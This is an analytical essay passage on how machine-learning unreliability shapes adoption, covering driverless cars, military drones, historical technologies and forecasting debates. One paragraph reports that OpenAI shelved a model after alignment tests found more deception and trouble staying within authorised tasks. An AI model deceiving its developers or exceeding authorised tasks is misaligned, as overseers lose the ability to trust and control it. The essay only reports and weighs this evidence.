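Waymo's freeway incidents injured nobody, so honesty was not the only difference between the two cases. Uber also ended its driverless programme after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. Still, the Cruise case shows why regulators need accurate reports more than faultless cars. They can restrict a car to conditions where a known fault is harmless, but not if its maker conceals the fault.

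### Drone boats and jets in American tests

The American armed forces publish nothing comparable to Waymo's mileage data. Most of what is known about failures of their newest drones comes from journalists whose sources leaked videos and internal documents. These sources may have grievances and are more likely to leak a failure than a success, so their accounts cannot be used to estimate how often the drones fail. Many of the reported faults were in ordinary control software or mechanical parts rather than in learned models.

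In August 2025 Reuters reported that a drone boat had stalled during a Navy test off California the month before. While staff tried to fix its software, another ran into it, flew over its deck and landed in the water. Saronic had built one of the boats and BlackSea the other. In an earlier test, a BlackSea boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, throwing the captain into the sea. Reuters's sources blamed a mixture of human error and software faults, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and control software from other suppliers. The Navy and both boat makers declined to comment on the incidents.

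The Pentagon paused a nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris, which supplied some of the control software. The boat makers fared better. BlackSea already had orders worth at least $160 million, and in December the Navy announced a $392 million agreement with Saronic.

The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 on failures at Anduril, a fast-growing American weapons company. In a Navy exercise that May, more than a dozen drone boats running its software rejected their commands and stopped. Stopping was their fail-safe response, but the drifting boats were a hazard to other vessels, and crews had to tow them in. Sailors warned in a report that the problems could lead to deaths. The newspaper also reported that a pilotless jet's engine was damaged in a ground test, and that Ukrainian soldiers stopped using Anduril's Altius attack drones in 2024 because they crashed or missed their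 targets.

Anduril replied that it tests often, expects failures and corrects them, and that the incidents did not point to basic flaws in its technology. This is a fair defence of failures in trials, which exist to find faults while they are still easy to fix, but a weaker defence of the Altius, which had already gone to soldiers in a war. Taiwan received its first Altius drones in August 2025, more than a year after Ukraine's soldiers had reportedly stopped using them. The pilotless jet first flew that October.

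### AI-guided drones in Ukraine

Ukraine has adopted AI guidance for small attack drones because its older ones were even less reliable. A pilot steers an older drone by radio, using the picture from its camera. Russian jamming often cuts the link in the last few hundred metres, and the drone misses. With AI guidance, the pilot marks a target on the screen while the link still works, and software on the drone recognises the target in each new picture and steers towards it.

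*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (Kateryna Bondar, 2025), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, estimates that such guidance raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. An army needs about seven drones for each hit at a 15% success rate, but fewer than two at 75%. These estimates come from people involved in the war, not from a controlled trial, and soldiers may choose easier targets for the guided drones. But the reported improvement is so large that even a considerably smaller one would be worth having.

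A military drone can be worth using even if it misses a quarter of the time, a failure rate that would rule out a driverless taxi, because a miss usually wastes only a cheap drone. Picking the wrong target is a more serious failure, so it matters that a person makes the choice. If the drone has lost its link to the operator, nobody can correct the software after the target is chosen, whereas the crew of a Patriot battery could in principle correct theirs.

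Adoption was limited at first. By Bondar's count, Ukraine bought about 10,000 AI-guided drones in 2024, out of nearly 2 million drones of all kinds. In 2025 the Pentagon paid the company Auterion about $50 million to supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits, or roughly $1,500 each.

Soldiers can quickly see whether a drone has missed, but often cannot tell why. The drone is usually destroyed, and jamming may have cut off its video before the end of the flight. The software, the motor, the pilot or the enemy could have caused the miss. Investigators of the V-2 failures had the same difficulty. Drone makers, however, can get reports from the front within hours and change the software within days.

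In war, the enemy also tries to cause distribution shift, which is mostly accidental in road traffic. Russian forces switch to new jamming frequencies, hide vehicles under nets and set out decoys. A guidance model that worked well in spring may do badly by autumn without any change to its software, so a drone's hit rate goes out of date much sooner than a driverless car's crash rate.

Drone makers have also sometimes won orders despite poor trials. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that the Virtus, an attack drone from the German company Stark, had missed its target in all four attempts during trials with British and German forces. Stark replied that it had failed a hundred times and that this was how it developed its products. In February 2026 the German parliament's budget committee approved initial orders worth more than €500 million from Stark and its competitor Helsing. European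 governments were anxious to rearm, and four attempts are too few to reject a design that engineers are still changing. If the drone's true hit rate were 50%, it would miss four times in a row about 6% of the time.

### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

Congress created the Pentagon's operational test office in 1983 so that someone other than a weapon's buyer would report whether the weapon worked. The office reported the F-35's false alarms, for example. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and ended its contractor support.

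Hegseth said the office duplicated work the armed services already did, and the cuts would save more than $300 million a year and get weapons to troops faster. Critics in Congress objected that the cuts would weaken independent oversight. Some duplication is likely in any system of outside checks, and removing it could save time. But the services want their own programmes to succeed. The Bureau of Ordnance tested its own torpedoes before the Second World War, and trusted its depth recorder over the evidence from the fishing nets.

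The timing made the cuts riskier. The Pentagon was trying to buy large numbers of drones quickly, and software that changes every few weeks needs more testing than a weapon whose design stays the same. Many of the drones came from small companies with little service experience.

### Two very different records

| | Waymo's cars | Military drones |
|---|---|---|
| Distance or hours in use | Waymo publishes its mileage | Mostly secret |
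| Failures | Crash reports are mandatory | Leaks, soldiers' accounts and some official reports |
| Who sees a failure | Passengers, police, other drivers and Waymo | Operators and makers, if the drone's data survive |
| Conditions | Change slowly, and the company can avoid some | An enemy changes them on purpose |
| Usual response to a fault | A recall or a limit on use | A software change, often with no public account |

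Publishing a drone's weaknesses during a war would help the enemy exploit them, but secrecy also prevents outsiders from calculating a failure rate or checking that a fix worked. A buyer's own analysts can still calculate the rate, without publishing anything, if the buyer records every launch and requires makers to hand over flight logs.

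## Do the historical patterns hold for machine learning?

Waymo has carried the public for about six years, and Ukraine's AI-guided drones are newer, so neither record is long enough to show how the adoption of machine learning will go over several decades. People who try to predict this usually pick an older technology, argue that machine learning resembles it in the ways that matter, and expect a similar result. Some conclude that unreliability will keep adoption slow. Others think that software is too different for the old cases to apply, that competition will push unreliable systems into use anyway, or that more people will die if we wait for reliability.

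### Steam boilers as a guide to software

*High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software* (Leveson, 1992) compared the software engineers of its day with the builders of early steam engines. James Watt's engines used low-pressure steam. Higher pressure would have made them more powerful and cheaper to run, but Watt opposed it because boilers might explode. His patent expired in 1800, and other engineers soon built high-pressure engines.

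The paper, reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021), cites an official estimate that 233 steamboat explosions killed 2,562 people in the United States between 1816 and 1848. Engineers added valves to release excess steam and lead plugs that were supposed to melt if the boiler overheated. Explosions kept increasing, partly because nobody properly understood what happened inside a boiler. Operators also had a financial reason to override the devices, and they and the owners got most of the blame. Congress did not pass an effective steamboat law until 1852.

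Leveson saw the same weaknesses in software. Engineers were building systems faster than they were learning why such systems failed, and relying on safety techniques based on untested assumptions. One of her examples is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose designers replaced the usual hardware interlocks with software. The machine gave patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, and some of them died.

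Leveson's comparison is useful because it identifies a cause and not just a resemblance. A safety device built on a wrong idea of why things fail is likely to prevent fewer accidents than expected, whether in a boiler or a computer, and an engineer can check a new system for that weakness. But the history of steam and electricity can also support different conclusions. Watt's campaign and some well-publicised accidents slowed high-pressure steam in England, which suggests that danger delays adoption, though perhaps not for long, since competitors built the engines anyway. Leveson also reports that critics blamed strict British rules on high-voltage electricity for Britain's lag behind the United States, while British engineers answered that the rules prevented fires and injuries.

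Famous failures are also a biased sample of new technologies. Few people outside Philadelphia have heard of the Lindenwold Line, for example, because its automated trains ran on time. Suppose 20 of every 100 new technologies have serious reliability problems, and historians write about three-quarters of those but only one in twenty of the others. A reader will find 15 histories of unreliable technologies and four of reliable ones, and may conclude that about 80% of new technologies are unreliable, rather than 20%.

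The opposite bias also exists, because an invention that was too unreliable to sell may leave no history. The technologies people remember are therefore mostly those whose makers eventually solved their problems. Senator Thomas Hart Benton, who helped defeat a bill on steamboat boilers, remarked that he had travelled widely without an accident and always asked on boarding whether the machinery was in good order. His account left out the passengers who had asked the same question and been killed in boiler explosions.

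### The case for slow adoption

The best-known argument that AI will be adopted slowly is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity, which took almost 40 years after Edison's first central power station to clearly raise productivity, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work.

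Narayanan and Kapoor see a further limit in safety-critical uses. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, became better than any human within hours, because a lost game harms nobody. Driverless cars also improve by practice, but their developers can expand each trial only as far as safety allows, so the process has taken more than two decades. They call the underlying problem a "capability-reliability gap", meaning that a system may be able to do a task without doing it dependably.

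Their main example of an unreliable model is a tool from the medical software company Epic that was meant to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly picking up diagnoses that doctors had already made rather than predicting them. The test shared an error with the model, as the Mark 14's depth recorder did with the torpedo.

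AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the main published reply, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, whereas the most aggressive ones determine how fast AI is adopted. A hospital needs meetings, contracts and training before it installs a sepsis tool, but a doctor can open a chatbot without any of these. In one study cited in the reply, 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

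Informal use is a good objection to any forecast based only on official purchases. But a doctor who asks an AI for a second opinion can reject it, so this use requires less reliability than a system that acts alone. The greater danger with informal use is that nobody counts the errors. The AI Futures Project also concedes that AI faces more barriers in industry, especially where companies need robots or have to refit factories.

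### How much of the evidence is out of date

*Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* (Carchidi, 2026) makes the stronger claim that even the most capable models cannot be trusted to work unsupervised where failures would cause harm. It also argues that current research is not heading towards the guarantees such uses need. The report appeared in March 2026, but many of the tests it cites used models from 2022 to early 2025.

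Two studies give more recent figures. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares AI forecasts with what happened over the following 18 months. Rabanser and colleagues tested AI agents, including models released up to mid-2026. Kapoor co-wrote the second study, so it is not independent of the case for slow adoption.

| Carchidi's evidence | Models tested | Newer evidence |
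|---|---|---|
| Success at planning how to stack blocks fell from 97.8% to 23.6% when solutions needed at least 20 steps | o1-preview, 2024 | Probably out of date. By April 2026 models completed 80% of tasks that take people three hours, though the tasks were different |
| Mathematical proofs contained flawed logic | Models from early 2025 | Out of date. By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics |
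| Changing one character between sample questions altered accuracy by up to 45.6% | GPT-4o | Partly holds. Many newer agents still failed when researchers reworded an instruction |
| Models made simple mistakes on old, easy tests | Gemini 1.5, Claude 3.5 and others | Partly holds. Newer agents were more accurate but still inconsistent |

Carchidi's best point is that a learned model doesn't guarantee correct answers, even if it solves 98% of problems. Fast Downward, an ordinary planning program, solved every problem in the block-stacking tests, including the long ones, and its method does guarantee correct answers. He therefore wants the US government to coordinate $1.5 billion of research over five years on "neuro-symbolic" systems, which combine learned models with explicit rules and logic.

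Such combinations make sense where engineers can write the rules down, as in the run-time monitors that the FAA is studying, but they help less on a busy street. Carchidi himself recalls that the Pentagon hoped to build intelligent weapons with hand-written rules in the 1980s, and that critics warned in 1984 that these systems would act inappropriately in situations nobody had anticipated. Rules guarantee correct behaviour only in the cases engineers foresaw, and developers turned to learning largely because they could not foresee enough cases.

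Carchidi's general claim also has a large exception in Waymo, whose cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. He cites the San Francisco power cut as a sign that the cars are not dependable. The power cut showed that they fail in unusual conditions, but a safety-critical system can fail this way and still be safer than what it replaces.

### Why software might be different

Much of the delay in older cases came from physical work. Mechanics have to take a geared turbofan apart to replace a contaminated disc, and BART needed almost two years to modify its trains. A software developer can send a correction to a whole fleet in hours. Every car can also benefit from one car's failure, whereas human drivers mostly learn from their own mistakes. If design fixes no longer take years, the old delays may be a poor guide to how long unreliability will delay machine learning.

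AI has also improved faster than most people expected. In August 2025 Todd predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. Models reached 94% by September 2026. In a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median estimate for when AI would solve a mathematical problem of Millennium Prize difficulty was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd found that superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, were among those who most underestimated progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

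Adoption beat the forecasts by a smaller margin. Most forecasters expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and they used it for 5.7%. Todd also agrees with most forecasters that AI has not yet had large effects on national income or employment. These findings fit Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between what AI can do and how much people use it, although revenue grew much faster than expected.

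Rapid progress could still close the reliability gap. If a model completes 80% of tasks that take people three hours, and its failures occur at a constant rate, it fails about once per 13 hours of such work. To complete 99.9% of them, it would have to fail only once in 3,000 hours. Its failure rate would have to fall by a factor of about 220, or nearly eight halvings, which would take about four years at one halving every six months. Reaching aviation's one failure in a billion hours would take about 13 years at the same pace.

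That pace is an assumption, and it would be hard to sustain because reliability growth has diminishing returns. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents' reliability rose much more slowly than their accuracy. Developers would also have to prove that reliability had improved. They could test office tasks by running thousands of copies of an agent at once, but for a car or an aircraft they would need real journeys or a trustworthy simulator.

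The AI Futures Project objects that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the task itself doesn't require decades of practice. AI systems could catch up by learning more from each example. This may well be right about learning, but it is less convincing about approval. In Downer's terms, human drivers are a familiar design. Society has vast experience of them and knows roughly how they fail, so an examiner can license a teenager after a short test. A new model with the same skill would have no such record.

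A fix that is distributed quickly may still not work. Waymo's cars kept entering closed freeway lanes months after the company's first corrections. An update can also spread a new fault to every car at once. In a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, an update that causes one crash per 100,000 miles would cause about six crashes on the first day. If the developer first sent it to 1% of the cars, it would cause about one crash in two and a half weeks. But good updates would also reach the other cars more slowly, so a careful developer gives up some of software's advantage in speed.

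*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply from 2026, questions the whole comparison with electricity. It argues that older technologies helped people to think or act, whereas AI may replace the thinking and so may not belong in the same group. It accepts that institutions are slow but attributes this to the institutions rather than to AI. Their slowness still matters a great deal when forecasting adoption, because a slow regulator delays good systems as well as bad ones.

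Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says the normal-technology framework holds unless there is a future discontinuity, such as AI systems starting to improve themselves. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect the pace of human and organisational change to limit AI's effects more than its capabilities do. If they are right, more reliable models would speed up adoption by less than an engineer might hope.

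According to Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, the argument for slow adoption depends on the prediction that nobody will quickly build an AI so general that past technologies stop being a guide. It also depends on people choosing to stay in control and maintain other safety measures, even when a capable system makes it tempting not to. History offers little evidence about the prediction, but it has many examples of people facing that choice, and they have not always chosen caution.

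### Competition and unreliable systems

Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, argued in *Technology Roulette* (2018) that competing for technological superiority does not necessarily make armed forces safer. They adopt complex systems they do not fully understand, and these interact with rivals' systems they understand even less. He expected some of these systems to fail or escape control. Danzig doubted that keeping a person involved in decisions would be enough protection, and recommended that rival countries plan together for accidents, since one country's mistake can harm the others.

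In a 2025 paper that Carchidi summarises, Missy Cummings says that generative AI, which produces text and images, largely skipped levels 4 to 6 of the Pentagon's scale for new technologies. The scale runs from level 1, basic research, to level 9, use in real operations, and levels 4 to 6 are for testing in increasingly realistic conditions. Military drones had 30 years of sustained research and development, while generative AI had none before companies began to sell it. Cummings wants governments to keep generative AI out of weapon control altogether.

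Hundreds of millions of people have since used these models, a kind of testing no military laboratory could match. But most of them wanted help with writing or information, so their use provides little evidence of how a model would behave with a weapon while an enemy tried to deceive it.

Civil aviation is the main counterexample. In *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (2020), Will Hunt looked for a race to cut safety standards in the industry and found little sign of one. Companies were introducing AI slowly, under strict existing rules. Hunt wrote before the current generation of AI, but airliner cockpits still have no certified learned systems, which suggests that his finding holds. Competition can still weaken safety in aviation. Boeing launched the 737 MAX to compete with the Airbus A320neo, and presented it as a small change to an old design.

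Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such races are common, and list steamboats, mining and early aviation among their examples. They argue that a race ends when regulators make companies pay for the harm they cause. For example, a company might be able to win $3 billion of business from a competitor by releasing a system a year early, with a 20% chance of an accident that does $20 billion of damage. The expected damage is $4 billion, so the company will wait if it would have to pay for all of it, but if it would have to pay for only a quarter, its expected cost is $1 billion and it will release the system.

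They also point out that the most careful driverless-car company, Waymo, has been the most successful, while Cruise and Uber left the business after serious accidents. This is encouraging, but it compares only a few companies, and Cruise's failure to be open with regulators mattered as well as its car's mistake. Steamboats are a less comforting example, because regulation reduced the explosions only after thousands of people had died.

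Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their argument. Nobody can hold an enemy liable for the accidents it causes by rushing, and a government at war may reasonably prefer an unreliable weapon to none. Their answer to Danzig therefore applies much better to companies than to armies.

A recent case shows that a company can hold back a product even in a close race. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, September 2026) reports that OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

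OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*. Unreliable behaviour had therefore blocked a release, but customers waited only weeks for a successor, whereas antilock brakes took 19 years to become compulsory again on American trucks. The fault appeared in tests before any customer depended on the model, and OpenAI did not need anyone's permission to replace it. But OpenAI also set the standard, ran the tests and decided when a model had passed, so the case is poor evidence of what a company would do if waiting threatened its survival.

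### The cost of waiting

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND argued in *The Enemy of Good* (2017) that waiting for nearly perfect driverless cars could cause deaths. They compared allowing the cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Their model calculated road deaths under each policy using the number of miles driven, the share driven by automated cars, and how fast those cars spread and improved.

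Nobody knew the right values for these quantities, so Kalra and Groves tried 500 combinations. Early release saved more lives than waiting in nearly all of them over about 15 years, and in all of them over about 50. In some, waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths.

A simplified version shows where numbers of this size come from. Suppose human drivers would cause 40,000 deaths a year, and driverless cars improve steadily from 10% safer than humans to 90% safer over ten years, whether or not anyone uses them. Once released, they take over another 5% of all driving each year.

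| Policy | Extra deaths compared with early release |
|---|---|
| Release now, at 10% safer | – |
| Wait ten years, until 90% safer | About 334,000 |
| Release now, then ban the cars from year 3 to year 22 | About 762,000 |

Only about 73,000 of the 334,000 deaths occur during the ten-year wait. The rest come later, because cars that arrive ten years late also take ten years longer to replace human drivers. The result therefore depends heavily on how quickly people adopt the cars, and less on how good the first ones are.

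If early accidents led to a ban as long as the gap in the truck-brake rules, early release would lead to about 430,000 more deaths than waiting (last row). This is an extreme assumption, since regulators have so far restricted Waymo's cars without banning them from city streets. But Cruise's driverless taxis never returned to service after one accident, so a company that releases a car too soon can lose the benefits of an early start.

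Regulators also need to know that a car is in fact 10% safer. By Kalra and Paddock's method, it would have to drive about 50 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating that difference in deaths. Injuries are about 70 times as frequent as deaths, so about 700 million miles would be enough to show a 10% difference in injuries. If cars are released as soon as they are slightly better than human drivers, they may in practice be released before anyone can tell that they are better.

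Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, attributes some of the delay to people's illusion that they drive better than average. If most people overrate themselves, they will turn down a car that is safer than they are. But it isn't irrational to want more than a 10% improvement on an average that includes drunk drivers.

Cummings objects that testing driverless cars on public roads makes the public bear the risk of developing the technology. A pedestrian killed by a driverless car never agreed to take part and might otherwise have lived. Kalra and Groves count every death equally, which is a defensible way to choose a policy but does not settle what a company owes the people it injures.

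The argument is strongest where the present situation is bad. Tens of thousands of people die on American roads each year, but airliner crashes cause so few deaths that even a cockpit system that halved the risk would save few lives, while a hidden fault in it could kill hundreds in a single crash.

### The facts that divide them

Much of the disagreement arises because some people are thinking of systems like airliners, and so expect slow adoption, while others are thinking of chatbots. Four facts about a system help explain why the same failure rate can keep one system from being adopted but not another.

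| | Do people see the failures? | Do fixes hold? | Who bears the harm? | Who can refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers before 1852 | Yes, but they cannot explain them | No | Passengers and crew | Passengers, who cannot judge the boiler |
| Waymo's cars | Usually | Not always at the first attempt | Passengers and other road users | Regulators and passengers |
| Chatbots that advise doctors | Often not | Hard to tell | Patients | Doctors, and patients if they know |
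| AI-guided attack drones | Misses yes, causes often not | Until the enemy adapts | Soldiers and bystanders | The army that buys them |

Visible failures do not always slow adoption. Steamboat explosions were plain to see, but for decades no authority had the power to keep a dangerous boiler out of service. Hidden failures can speed up adoption, because users who don't notice errors have no reason to stop. The market alone may therefore not keep unreliable chatbots out of medicine, and there is less reason to expect slow adoption where errors are hardest to count.

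The claim that software is different depends most on whether fixes last. The comparison with BART will look weak if Waymo's next correction keeps its cars out of closed lanes, because a fault that restricted the service for months will have disappeared from every car at once. It will look much stronger if each correction causes new problems elsewhere.

The people harmed by an unreliable technology often cannot refuse it. Truck owners paid for antilock brakes that mostly protected people in other vehicles, and pedestrians cannot decline to share a street with a driverless car. Unreliability tends to delay a technology when a regulator can refuse it on the public's behalf, as in aviation. If only the buyer can refuse, adoption depends on how much of the harm falls on the buyer, though in a war it may depend more on what the enemy is doing.
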